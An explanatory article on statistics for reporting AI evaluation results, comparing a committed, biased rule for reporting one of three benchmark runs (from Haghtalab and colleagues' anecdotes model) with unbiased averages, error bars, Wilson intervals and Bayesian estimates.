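# Can a committed, biased summary of a few AI evaluation runs inform a developer better than an unbiased one?

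## The evaluator, the developer and the reporting rule

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do, or how safely it does it. Usually an evaluator, which may be an outside testing firm or a team inside the developer's company, runs the system and sees everything that happens. A developer reads a short account of the results and then releases the system, trains it further, adds a safeguard or buys a different one. A reporting rule is the procedure that turns any possible set of results into the account the developer reads. "Report the average" and "report the best run" are both reporting rules. Standard statistical practice favours rules that are right on average. Some economic theory suggests that, when the evaluator can pass on very little, a rule that is wrong on average by a known amount may inform the developer better.

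Suppose a software company is thinking of replacing its coding agent (an AI model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools as it goes). The current agent solves 23% of the tasks in a benchmark. An evaluator puts the new agent through the whole benchmark three times, each time being one run, and gets 22%, 24% and 26%. The evaluator can report only one number to the company. The lowest would make the new agent look worse than the current one, while the highest would show a three-point gain and probably lead the company to switch.

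These scores are invented, but the spread between them is ordinary. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. They ran each of twelve combinations of model, supporting software and sampling setting ten times. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent averaged 23.9%, with scores from 21.4% to 26.4%. The differences persisted even at temperature zero, a setting that in theory removes the randomness from a model's choice of words. The three note that most researchers run an agent once per task and publish that score.

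Developers get so few runs mainly because runs are expensive. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists what one pass over each of five agent benchmarks cost in June 2026. A pass over SWE-bench Verified cost between $715 and $935 depending on the model, and the most expensive pass, Claude 5 on SWE-bench Multimodal, cost $2,270. Some passes are far cheaper. Running Gemini 3.1 Pro on the 54 tasks of Commit0 cost $64, and *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a median of $163 for a SWE-bench Verified run on one public leaderboard. But a team that is tuning an agent may pay for dozens of passes, and small improvements take many runs to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) summarises a power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues, which calls for about 9 runs to detect a two-point gain and about 36 to detect a one-point gain. At $760 a pass, the June price for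 GPT-5.5, those runs would cost $6,840 and $27,360. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) therefore treats choosing an agent as a decision under a budget, in which the buyer has to ration even the trial runs.

An evaluator has three runs rather than thirty because runs are expensive, but that doesn't explain why the developer should receive only one number, since reporting a second would cost nothing.

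### Bias, variance and squared error

The true value, θ, is the average score the agent would get over infinitely many runs. The noise is the difference between a single run's score and θ. The developer's prior is its belief about θ before reading the report, and its posterior is its revised belief afterwards.

If the developer has to act on a single number, and its loss is the squared difference between that number and θ, its best choice is the posterior mean, which is the average of θ under its revised view. Suppose a report leaves the developer 70% confident that θ is 20 and 30% confident that it is 30. The posterior mean is 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 30 = 23. Acting on 23 gives an expected squared error of 0.7 × 3² + 0.3 × 7² = 21. Acting on 20, the likelier of the two values, gives 0.3 × 10² = 30.

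Under a given reporting rule, the evaluator reports a number R, whose average is m, and the true value is θ. The rule's bias is m − θ, and its variance is the average squared distance between R and m. Its mean squared error is the average squared distance between R and θ, which always equals the variance plus the square of the bias. This is because the error R − θ is the sum of R − m and m − θ. Squaring that sum gives the square of each part plus a cross term, which averages to zero because R − m does.

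The example below uses invented numbers. The true value is 24, and each rule leads to one of three equally likely reports.

| | Possible reports | Bias | Variance | Mean squared error | Error after subtracting the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 20, 24, 28 | 0 | 10.67 | 10.67 | 10.67 |
| Rule B | 26, 27, 28 | +3 | 0.67 | 9.67 | 0.67 |

Rule B's reports are always too high, by 2, 3 or 4 points, so the mean squared error is (4 + 9 + 16) / 3 = 9.67, which is 0.67 of variance plus 3² of bias. Even a developer who took the reports at face value would do slightly better with Rule B than with Rule A. A developer who knew that Rule B runs three points high on average, and subtracted three, would get 23, 24 or 25, with a sixteenth of Rule A's mean squared error. This correction removes the bias completely and leaves the variance unchanged. The numbers in this example favor Rule B, and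 the example doesn't show whether an evaluator with three real runs could find a rule of this kind.

### Two things people mean by "biased"

From here on, "bias" has its statistical meaning, which is the average gap between the reported value and the true one, whatever anyone intended. In ordinary speech, a biased report is one slanted to mislead. A report can be biased in either sense without being biased in the other. An evaluator that always sends its best run, and says so, has a large statistical bias but deceives nobody. An evaluator that sends the best run for products it likes and the worst run for products it dislikes might have an average gap of zero across all products, while misleading its readers about every one.

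(Economists have a third use. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) write of a "biased expert" and mean one whose interests differ from those of the person taking the advice. The name for that here is the interest gap.)

A reader can correct for statistical bias only if they know the reporting rule. In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, Guo and Spiess (2026) distinguish two kinds of reader of a selective summary. A sophisticated reader accounts for how the author chose what to show, while a naive reader takes what is shown at face value and fills in the rest with a best guess. If the summary reports "26%, the best of three runs", only the sophisticated reader adjusts the figure downward. Guo and Spiess mostly study authors who share their readers' aims, but they point out that an author with other aims could deceive readers through selection alone, even if every item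 shown were accurate.

Knowing the rule may still not be enough, because the developer can correct a report by subtracting a fixed amount only if the bias is the same whatever the true value is. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave four AI models up to three attempts at each task in a benchmark built on business software. Keeping the best attempt at each task raised scores by roughly 8 percentage points over a single attempt. If an evaluator reported the best-of-three score as the single-attempt score, its rule would have a bias of about +8 points. But the gain varied substantially between models, so subtracting 8 points from every score would lower some too much and others too little.

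The size of the bias can depend on the agent's true pass rate. If an agent passes a task with probability p, it passes at least one of three independent attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)³. At p = 0.5 that is 0.875, a bias of 0.375. At p = 0.9 it is 0.999, a bias of only 0.099, because a probability cannot exceed 1. A developer could correct for this by inverting the formula instead of subtracting a constant, but only if it knew that the formula applied.

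### Three older models of reporting

For more than forty years, economists have studied the relation between an informed party, called the sender, and a party that acts, called the receiver. Much depends on whether anything binds the sender to a reporting rule.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) assumes that the sender is bound by a rule fixed in advance. In its example, a prosecutor chooses how to investigate and must then report the finding truthfully. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A perfect investigation would produce 30 convictions. The prosecutor gets more from an investigation that returns "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A "guilty" finding is then right half the time, which is just enough for the judge to convict all 60, even though she knows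 how the investigation was designed. She gains nothing from it, because she wrongly convicts 30 people, and with no evidence she would have acquitted everyone and been wrong about the 30 who are guilty. So a sender's power to fix a rule in advance does not guarantee that the receiver benefits.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, drop the binding rule. Their sender knows the truth and can say anything without penalty, which economists call cheap talk. Precise claims then lose their credibility, because a sender who wants a higher action would have a reason to say 73 when the truth is 70 if the receiver would believe it. In equilibrium the sender reveals only which interval the truth lies in, and under further assumptions the receiver does better as the two parties' preferences grow more alike.

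*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models the sender as a salesman who may hide data about his product but may not falsify it. If the buyer can tell when something is missing, she assumes the worst about it, so the salesman discloses everything. If she can take in only some of the data, say one result out of three, there is an equilibrium in which he always shows her the most favourable. An evaluator who has three runs and only one line to report them in is in a worryingly similar position.

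### The model

*Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) starts from the same restriction as Milgrom's second case. The sender holds several true data points (anecdotes) and can pass on only one, unaltered. Unlike Milgrom's salesman, who wants only to sell, this sender also cares whether the receiver's action fits the facts. The paper solves the problem with and without commitment. Under commitment, the sender fixes the rule before seeing the data and cannot depart from it, and the receiver knows the rule. (Kamenica and Gentzkow's clearest real case is the clinical trial, whose design researchers must register before they enrol a patient.) Haghtalab and colleagues had newspapers, politicians and investors in mind. Treating the evaluator as the sender and the developer as the receiver is an inference, and the model fits them better in some places than in others.

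The evaluator makes n runs, and each one equals the true value plus its own noise:

xᵢ = θ + εᵢ, for i = 1, …, n.

The noise terms are independent and come from the same distribution. Both parties know that distribution and n, but only the evaluator sees the results. In the version that matters most here, the evaluator knows nothing about θ beyond those results, which the paper calls having no foresight. The evaluator sends one run to the developer, who then chooses an action a, a number representing how good the developer will treat the agent as being.

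The developer's payoff is −(a − θ)², so it wants its action a to match the truth θ. The evaluator's payoff is −(a − θ − Δ)², so it wants an action Δ higher. The paper gives each party its own shift, but only the difference matters, so we can set the developer's to zero without loss of generality. If Δ is 2, the evaluator would like the developer to act as though the agent scored two points better than it does, perhaps because the evaluator hopes for more business from the agent's maker. If Δ is 0, the two want the same thing. Each side knows what the other wants.

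The last assumption is a flat prior, meaning that before the report the developer regards every value of θ on the number line as equally plausible. No proper probability distribution has this shape, since its total would be infinite, but a single run is enough to produce a proper posterior. The assumption is made for convenience and is plainly false for AI evaluation, because a solve rate lies between 0% and 100% and the company in the example knows how its current agent scores. A developer with that kind of knowledge would respond to a surprising report with an estimate closer to what it expected. Squared error also fits the example only roughly, because the company is choosing whether to switch, and a small error near the threshold can matter more than a large one far from it.

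With a flat prior, the developer can correct for the bias of any rule that moves with the data, meaning that if every run came out five points higher, the reported number would be five points higher too. Rules that send the lowest run, the middle run or the run closest to the evaluator's best estimate all qualify, but a rule that sends the run closest to zero does not. For a rule that qualifies, the bias β is the same at every true value θ, and Haghtalab and colleagues prove that the developer can do no better than to subtract it from the reported run x and act on x − β. The remaining error, x − β − θ, averages zero, so the developer's loss is the variance of the reported run and does not depend on the size of the bias.

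An unbiased rule therefore gets no credit for being unbiased, and has to win on variance like any other. Haghtalab and colleagues proved that with three runs and one particular shape of noise it loses. For an evaluator that holds three runs, may send only one and has bound itself to a rule the developer knows, the question is which rule makes

E[(x − β − θ)²]

as small as possible, when that rule has a β other than zero, and whether the advantage survives once the evaluator can send more than one run, makes more of them, cannot be held to its rule, or writes for a developer who does not subtract.

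## The case for a biased rule when only one of three runs is reported

Haghtalab and colleagues prove in Proposition 5 of *Communicating with Anecdotes* that when the noise is uniform and the evaluator has three runs, the best rule it can commit to is biased. Uniform noise means that each run lands within a fixed distance of the true value, with every position in that range equally likely.

In this proposition, the rule that minimizes the developer's loss is also the best rule for a committed evaluator, whatever the interest gap Δ. The rule is biased only because bias makes the single reported number more informative. Unlike Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, the evaluator doesn't gain at the other party's expense.

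The proof, in the paper's Appendix B, derives the best unbiased rule and its loss, then gives a biased rule with a smaller loss.

### What three runs tell the evaluator

Let the noise have a width of 1, so that a run falls at most 1/2 above or below θ. Call the three runs x₁, x₂ and x₃, from lowest to highest. Since no run can be more than 1/2 away from θ, the highest run rules out every θ below x₃ − 1/2, and the lowest rules out every θ above x₁ + 1/2. Any θ between those limits would have produced the three results with the same probability, and a flat prior gives no reason to prefer one over another. The evaluator's best estimate is therefore the midpoint of the lowest and highest runs:

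M = (x₁ + x₃) / 2.

The middle run doesn't affect the estimate or its limits. If runs land within 5 points of an agent's true solve rate and the three scores are 22, 24 and 26, as in the software company's example, the true rate must be at least 21, given the highest score, and at most 27, given the lowest. The best estimate is the midpoint, 24. All three figures would be the same if the middle score were 22.5 or 25.9. The ordinary average would change with the middle score, and for uniform noise it is a slightly worse estimate. If the noise range has width 1, the average's expected squared error is 1/36 (about 0.028), compared with 1/40 (0.025) for the midpoint.

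The evaluator would like to send M, but it may send only one of the runs, and M almost never equals one. The developer's error therefore has two parts. One is the gap between M and the truth, which no reporting rule can change, and the other is the gap between M and the developer's corrected estimate, which depends entirely on the rule. Because M is a posterior mean, the two gaps are uncorrelated, so the developer's loss is the sum of their mean squares. Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues (2021), in *Persuading with Anecdotes*, the working paper that became *Communicating with Anecdotes*, call the second term the signaling loss. For three uniform runs, the developer's loss is 0.025 plus the signaling loss.

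### The best unbiased rule

With an unbiased rule, the developer has no bias to subtract, so the evaluator should send the run closest to M. That is always the middle run, x₂, because M is the midpoint of x₁ and x₃, and x₂ lies between them.

To find the loss, place the true value at 1/2, so that all runs fall between 0 and 1. (With a flat prior, any other position gives the same answer.) The middle run is below a given number w if all three runs are below w or if exactly two are, which has probability

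w³ + 3w²(1 − w).

The average squared distance between the middle run and 1/2 is then 1/20, or 0.05. Half of that comes from the evaluator's own uncertainty, and the summary adds the other half. The middle run is still much better than a run picked at random, which would leave the developer with a loss of 1/12, or about 0.083.

### A biased rule that beats it

The alternative is a targeting rule: the evaluator calculates M, adds a fixed offset r, and sends the run closest to M + r. When r is zero, this is the middle-run rule. Haghtalab and colleagues set r to 1/5 in the proof.

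A target above the midpoint is always closer to the highest run than to the lowest, so the evaluator never sends the lowest. It sends the middle run only if the target is below the halfway point between x₂ and x₃, which works out as

x₂ − x₁ > 2r.

With an offset of 1/5, the evaluator sends the highest run unless the middle run is more than 2/5 above the lowest, so it sends the highest run about 78% of the time.

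The next step is the probability that the reported run falls below w. For w greater than 2r, the expression in the proof simplifies to

w³ + 3(1 − w)(w − 2r)².

The first term covers the cases in which all three runs are below w. The second covers the cases in which only the lower two are below w and they are far enough apart for the evaluator to send the middle one. Using this distribution, Haghtalab and colleagues calculate that a developer who subtracts 1/5 from the reported run has an average squared error of about 0.036. The best unbiased rule has an average squared error of 0.05, so no unbiased rule can be the best one.

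The figure of 0.036 slightly understates the advantage. A targeting rule's offset and its bias are different quantities, because the run closest to the target may lie on either side of it. An offset of 1/5 produces a bias of 0.2176, and a developer who subtracts that bias has a loss of 0.0358, compared with 0.0361 for one who subtracts the offset. The proof holds without the more exact figure, since the developer's best response can only do better than the response used in the proof.

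### The best offset

The proof needs only one biased rule that wins, so it doesn't look for the best one. A short calculation finds it.

Three runs divide the range from 0 to 1 into four gaps: one below the lowest run, two between neighboring runs, and one above the highest. The four gaps are statistically interchangeable when the noise is uniform. Each has an average length of 1/4 and an average squared length of 1/10, and the product of the lengths of any two gaps is 1/20 on average.

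Let W be the distance from the top of the range down to the reported run. W always includes the gap above the highest run. The evaluator reports the middle run when the gap between the lowest and middle runs is longer than 2r, and W then also includes the gap between the middle and highest runs.

Now write u = 1 − 2r. The chance that a particular gap is longer than 2r is u³. When it is, cutting 2r out of it leaves a range of length u, which the runs divide in the same way as before, only on a smaller scale. Average lengths shrink by a factor of u, and average squares and products by u². So

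average of W = 1/4 + u³ × u/4 = (1 + u⁴) / 4,

average of W² = 1/10 + u³ × (u²/10 + 2u²/20) = 1/10 + u⁵/5.

The developer's loss is the variance of the reported run, which is the same as the variance of W. Subtracting the square of the first average from the second gives

loss = 0.0375 − u⁴/8 + u⁵/5 − u⁸/16.

The bias is (1 − u⁴)/4. When u is 1, the formulas give the middle-run rule, with a loss of 0.05. When u is 0, the offset is 1/2 and the evaluator always sends the highest run, which gives a loss of 0.0375. The table is a worked example based on these formulas, and only the 0.05 is published.

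| What the developer receives | Bias | Loss | Error added by the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A run picked at random | 0 | 0.0833 | 0.0583 |
| The middle run (offset 0) | 0 | 0.0500 | 0.0250 |
| The run closest to M + 0.1 | 0.148 | 0.0414 | 0.0164 |
| The run closest to M + 0.2 | 0.218 | 0.0358 | 0.0108 |
| The run closest to M + 0.228 | 0.228 | 0.0356 | 0.0106 |
| The highest run (offset 0.5 or more) | 0.250 | 0.0375 | 0.0125 |
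| M itself, or all three runs | 0 | 0.0250 | 0 |

The derivative of the loss with respect to the offset is zero when u⁴ − 2u + 1 = 0. One solution, u = 1, is the middle-run rule, which is the worst targeting rule. The other, u ≈ 0.544, gives the best targeting rule, with an offset of about 0.228. Its loss is 0.0356, and it cuts the error added by the summary from 0.025 to about 0.0106.

At the best offset, the bias β equals the offset. A developer who subtracts β from the reported run gets closest to M when the evaluator sends the run closest to M + β, so an evaluator using any other offset could reduce the loss by switching to β, even if the developer kept subtracting the same amount. The middle-run rule also meets this condition, with an offset and a bias of zero, so meeting it doesn't guarantee a good rule.

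Haghtalab and colleagues show in the 2021 paper that, for any given bias, the best rule that moves with the data is a targeting rule, so 0.0356 is the minimum among rules that move with the data. They also give an example, with two runs and noise that has two separate peaks, in which a rule that doesn't move with the data does better. That rule chooses a run based on where the scores fall on the number line, so the reported number also gives some information about whether both runs came from the same peak. Proposition 5 does not cover such rules.

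The gain from bias is moderate. If runs land within 5 points of the true solve rate, the developer's typical error (the square root of its loss) is 2.24 points with the middle run and 1.89 with the best biased rule. With all three runs it would be 1.58. The simplest biased rule, always sending the highest run, achieves most of the improvement, with a typical error of 1.94 points, and the evaluator doesn't have to calculate a midpoint or an offset.

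### Why the highest run is more useful than the middle one

The effect is easiest to see with two runs, a case that Haghtalab and colleagues treat in the 2021 paper. If the noise is symmetric, the evaluator's best estimate is the average of the two runs, and both runs are equally far from it. But the evaluator can let the developer know which side of the average the reported run is on by always sending the lower run or always sending the higher. If the evaluator sometimes sends one and sometimes the other, the developer doesn't know whether to adjust upward or downward. For uniform noise, always sending the higher run reduces the developer's loss from 1/12 to 1/18.

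The middle of the three runs is never farther from M than the highest run is, but it may be above or below M, and the developer can't tell which. The highest run is always above M, by half the distance between the lowest and highest runs. That half-distance averages 1/4, so the developer can subtract 1/4 from the highest run to estimate M.

Before any correction, the average squared distance from M is 0.025 for the middle run and 0.075 for the highest. But 0.0625 of that 0.075 is the square of the constant 1/4, which the developer removes by subtracting 1/4 from the highest run. That leaves 0.0125, half the middle run's figure. The middle run's difference from M averages zero, so subtracting a constant would not reduce its error.

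Haghtalab and colleagues point out that because M is calculated from the lowest and highest runs, it correlates more strongly with them than with the middle run. They describe the correlation with the middle run as "much less", which slightly overstates the difference. For three uniform runs, M has a correlation of 0.82 with the highest run and 0.71 with the middle one.

They also write that extreme runs are more informative than moderate ones only about the evaluator's estimate, not about the true state of the world. This is right when the developer doesn't know the reported run's rank, but wrong when it knows that the run is the highest of three. Reporting the highest run then gives a loss of 0.0375 against the true value, while reporting the middle run gives 0.05. The developer's loss is a fixed 0.025 plus its error about M, so any rule that is more informative about M is also more informative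 about the truth.

This argument depends on the evaluator learning about the agent only from the runs. If it already knew θ from another source but could still send only one run, its estimate would not depend on the highest and lowest runs, and it would do best to send the run closest to θ. For three uniform runs, this rule is unbiased and has a loss of 0.025, and any offset would increase the loss.

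### From three runs to a corrected estimate

Suppose the company's new agent has a true solve rate of 24%, which nobody knows, and runs land anywhere within 5 points of it. This spread is wider than Bjarnason and colleagues measured on most coding agents, but it makes the arithmetic easy. One unit in the table above equals 10 points, so the best offset and the bias are both 2.28 points.

The three noise terms are −3, −2 and +3, so the evaluator sees scores of 21, 22 and 27. It calculates the midpoint, 24, and adds 2.28 to get a target of 26.28. It then reports the closest score, 27. The developer knows the rule, subtracts 2.28, and acts on 24.72. Under the middle-run rule, the evaluator would have reported 22 and the developer would have acted on that.

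The table repeats these steps for three more sets of runs with the same midpoint.

| Runs | Run sent under the biased rule | Developer's corrected estimate | Estimate under the middle-run rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21, 22, 27 | 27 | 24.72 | 22 |
| 20, 27, 28 | 27 | 24.72 | 27 |
| 22, 24, 26 | 26 | 23.72 | 24 |
| 23, 24, 25 | 25 | 22.72 | 24 |

The biased rule does better in the first two sets, where the middle run is close to one of the others. In the second set, the evaluator sends the same run under both rules, and the biased rule does better only because the developer subtracts 2.28. The developer receives a 27 in both sets and can't tell them apart, but the same correction works for both.

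When the runs are evenly spaced, the middle run equals the midpoint and the biased rule does worse, though by only 0.28 points for the company's original scores of 22, 24 and 26. The biased rule does worst when all three runs are close together, as in the last row, because the developer still subtracts the full 2.28 even though the highest run is barely above the midpoint. But with noise this wide, three runs land within two points of one another only about 10% of the time. Lopsided sets, where the middle-run rule makes its large errors, are much more common.

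The biased rule's advantage is less clear when the company is deciding whether to switch agents. Suppose it switches whenever its estimate for the new agent is above the current agent's 23%. If the new agent's true rate is 24%, the company wrongly keeps the old agent 35% of the time under the middle-run rule and 28% of the time under the best biased rule. Knowing all three runs would reduce that to 26%. But if the true rate is 22%, the company wrongly switches 35% of the time under the middle-run rule and 36% of the time under the biased one.

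The two cases differ because the biased rule produces lopsided errors. After the correction, the estimate is never more than 2.7 points too high, but it can be as much as 7.3 points too low. Since the average error is zero, the estimate must be slightly too high more often than it is too low, which causes some unwarranted switches. An evaluator could instead commit to the mirror-image rule, with a target 2.28 points below the midpoint, and would then usually send the lowest run. The loss in squared error would be the same, but the two error rates would swap. So a company that minds one kind of mistake more than the other should care about the direction of the rule's bias, even though the two directions are equally good under Proposition 5.

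### The 2021 abstract and the counterexample

The abstract of the 2021 working paper suggests the opposite of Proposition 5. In the abstract, Haghtalab and colleagues write that a sender whose rule the receiver can observe "will choose an unbiased and maximally informative communication scheme", regardless of how their preferences differ.

But the body of the April 2021 paper already contains the counterexample, also as Proposition 5, with the same offset of 1/5 and the same losses of 1/20 and 0.036. A general result a few pages earlier favors the unbiased rule, but it holds only for certain well-behaved kinds of noise and with enough runs, two conditions that the abstract leaves out.

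Haghtalab and colleagues are more careful in the 2022 version. In the abstract, they now write that a committed sender will "generally" report the most representative anecdote, and only "for common distributions". They warn in a footnote that even when the two parties want exactly the same thing, they may both prefer a biased rule. In the section on commitment, they keep the three-run example but drop the two-run one. In a two-page summary for ITCS 2024, a conference on theoretical computer science, they write only that a committed sender will send "the most informative signal", which is correct whether or not the best rule is biased.

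## The case for the unbiased average with its uncertainty

Most people who write about AI evaluation would reject the restriction to one run. They would say an evaluator with three runs should report the average of all three and how far it might be from the truth. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, "take it as read that LLM evals should come with error bars" and argue only about how to calculate them. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (2026) recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. Few evaluators follow this advice. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a survey that found only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

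The software company's scores of 22%, 24% and 26% average 24%. Their standard deviation is 2 points, which divided by √3 gives a standard error of about 1.2 points, the typical distance between such an average and the true value. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 21.7% to 26.3%. Because three runs are very few for estimating a standard deviation, the textbook adjustment (the t-distribution) widens the interval to between 19% and 29%. The current agent's 23% is inside both intervals, so the company can see that it can't tell from three runs which agent is better. It couldn't have learned that from a single score unless it already knew how noisy the runs were, as the developer in Haghtalab and colleagues' model does.

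### Miller's error bars

Much of the current advice comes from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). Miller, who works at Anthropic, wants researchers to design evaluations as informative experiments instead of competing for the highest score.

Miller assumes that the questions in a benchmark are a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The true score is then the average over that whole population. This is more ambitious than θ, the average over infinitely many runs of the same benchmark. The score on question i is

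sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ,

where xᵢ is the model's average score on that question and εᵢ is the luck of one attempt. For N questions with an average score of s̄, the standard error is

SE = √( Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / (N(N − 1)) ).

For pass-or-fail questions, the standard error (SE) is approximately √(s̄(1 − s̄)/N). The 95% interval is s̄ ± 1.96 × SE. This interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent draws approximately follows a bell curve.

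Benchmark questions often aren't independent. A reading test may ask ten questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all ten wrong. To account for this, Miller multiplies the deviations from the average for every pair of questions that share a passage, sums the products, divides by the square of the number of questions, and adds the result to the squared standard error. On DROP, a reading benchmark, this correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34.

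Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of ignoring such clusters on GSM-Symbolic, a mathematics benchmark with many variants of each problem template. The score's standard deviation was 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. The ordinary interval was about as wide in both cases, so its coverage (the share of intervals that contain the true score) fell from 99% to 51%.

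When two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends calculating the difference on each question and then averaging the differences. A hard question tends to lower both scores, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels out. In Miller's example, where both models' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the difference on a single question, from 1/6 to 1/12. (Miller writes 1/9 instead of 1/12, an arithmetic slip.) The Canadian AI Safety Institute suggests comparing scores of 83 and 87 out of 100 by checking whether their intervals overlap. That check is less sensitive, because two intervals can overlap even when the question-by-question differences clearly favor one model.

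The same reasoning gives the number of questions that an evaluator needs. To detect a true difference of δ with 80% probability, at a 5% false-positive rate, the evaluator needs about

N = 7.85 × V / δ²

questions, where V is the variance of the difference on a single question. For a difference of 3 percentage points, Miller's V of 1/9 gives 969 questions, and the corrected 1/12 gives about 727.

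### When there are few results

Bowyer and colleagues accept these methods for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but many newer benchmarks have far fewer, such as a 15-question mathematics competition and a set of 75 machine-learning competitions. To test the standard interval, they drew true pass rates at random between 0 and 1, simulated evaluations of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often the interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time.

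The interval is least reliable when every answer is right or every answer is wrong. If s̄ is 1 or 0, then √(s̄(1 − s̄)/N) is zero, and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100% or 0%. With three pass-or-fail results, if every true pass rate is equally likely, the agent passes all three or fails all three half the time, so a nominal 95% interval contains the true rate less than half the time.

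The bootstrap, a popular alternative, has the same problem. It draws new samples with replacement from the observed results and uses the spread of their averages as the interval. If all the observed results are passes, every new sample will be all passes too.

The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids this. The standard method calculates the standard error from the observed pass rate. The Wilson interval instead contains every possible true rate p that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from p. Arawjo compared the three methods in simulations with twelve true pass rates from 2% to 98%.

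| Number of results | Standard interval | Bootstrap | Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.1% | 69.4% | 95.6% |
| 30 | 80.3% | 79.7% | 95.9% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 87.8% | 95.2% |
| 80 | 90.1% | 90.4% | 96.0% |
| 100 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 94.6% |

All the figures are coverage rates for intervals that should contain the true rate 95% of the time. The low figures partly reflect the extreme pass rates in the simulation. An agent with a true pass rate of 98% passes all 15 questions 74% of the time, and each time the standard interval misses the true rate. When Arawjo drew samples of 15 from real benchmark results, the standard interval's coverage rose to 84.9%, and Wilson's was 96.1%.

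Arawjo built these findings into evalstats, a free software package that picks an interval method automatically. It reports no statistics for fewer than 15 results, so it gives none to an evaluator with only three pass-or-fail results. Three runs of a 500-task benchmark, however, would provide plenty of task-level results.

### Three passes in three runs

Suppose an evaluator runs an agent three times on one safety task, and it passes every time. The average is 100%, and the standard interval runs from 100% to 100%.

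Wilson's method keeps every true rate p for which

1 − p ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/3).

Squaring both sides and dividing by 1 − p gives 1 − p ≤ 1.28p, so p must be at least 0.44. The interval runs from 44% to 100%, which is a much better description of the evidence from three passes.

Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian method, which starts from a prior in which every pass rate is equally likely. After S passes in N runs, the posterior is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + N − S, and its mean is

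(S + 1) / (N + 2).

If we treat the agent as though it had already passed once and failed once before the evaluation began, three passes in three runs give an estimated pass rate of 4/5, or 0.8. The middle 95% of the posterior extends from 0.40 to 0.99.

If the true pass rate is p, this estimate averages (3p + 1)/5 with three runs, so its bias is (1 − 2p)/5. On average, it is too low for agents with p above 1/2 and too high for those with p below 1/2. The table compares its expected squared error, which is its variance plus its squared bias, with that of the raw average.

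| True pass rate | Error of the raw average | Bias of the posterior mean | Error of the posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.083 | 0 | 0.030 |
| 0.80 | 0.053 | −0.12 | 0.034 |
| 0.90 | 0.030 | −0.16 | 0.036 |
| 0.99 | 0.003 | −0.196 | 0.040 |

If all pass rates are equally likely, the raw average has an error of 0.056 and the posterior mean has an error of 0.033. The posterior mean has the smaller error when the true rate is between about 12% and 88%, and the larger error outside that range. It would therefore be a poor choice for an agent that almost never fails, unless the evaluator replaced the uniform prior with one that favored high pass rates.

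So some leading advocates of error bars already recommend a biased estimate for small samples. Unlike the bias of the rules in Proposition 5, this estimate's bias depends on the true pass rate, so the developer can't remove it by subtracting a constant. But anyone who knows that there were three runs can turn 0.8 back into three passes, since 0.8 × 5 − 1 = 3, so the posterior mean carries the same information as the raw average.

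Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) prove in *Don't Pass@k* that, with a uniform prior, ranking models by posterior mean gives the same order as ranking them by average score. For pass-or-fail questions, the posterior mean is the average multiplied by N/(N + 2), plus 1/(N + 2), where N is now the number of attempts at each question. This moves every score toward one half without changing the order. The result requires every model to have the same number of attempts. On a single question, an agent with 3 passes in 3 attempts has a higher average than one with 27 in 30, but a lower posterior mean (0.8 against 0.875).

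Hariri and colleagues also compared the average with Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. They ranked eleven models on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition (HMMT). Rankings by average took about 44 attempts per question to settle into the final order, compared with about 70 for Pass@k. This comparison favors the average, because they defined the final order as the ranking by average after 80 attempts.

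### More questions or more runs

An evaluator with a fixed budget has to choose between running new questions and repeating old ones. If it attempts each of N questions K times, then in Miller's framework the variance of the average score is

(variance between questions + variance between attempts / K) / N.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the first part data noise and the second prediction noise. Repeating questions reduces only prediction noise. Miller considers a case where the questions' pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A second attempt at every question cuts the variance by a third, and four attempts cut it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds. Doubling the number of questions would halve the variance with the same number of runs as a second attempt. So a developer who wants to know how an agent would do on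 similar tasks gains more from adding questions than from repeating them. For a developer who cares only about this benchmark, data noise is irrelevant and repeated runs are the only way to reduce the error.

Repeated runs also help an evaluator show how precise its score is. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) consider 880 coding tasks with five planned runs of each, and aim to estimate the average of all 4,400 results. If all five runs of each task agree, one run per task gives the exact average. But an evaluator with only one run per task can't know that they agree, so it has to report a wide interval. Cheng and colleagues therefore run every task once and a random 220 twice, for 1,100 runs. If the paired runs seldom disagree, the unseen runs probably resemble the seen ones, and the interval can be narrower. They tested this by replaying recorded results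 from the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench for 16 model configurations. For 15 of them, their interval was narrower on average than one from 1,100 runs chosen at random, with a median reduction of 30.6%.

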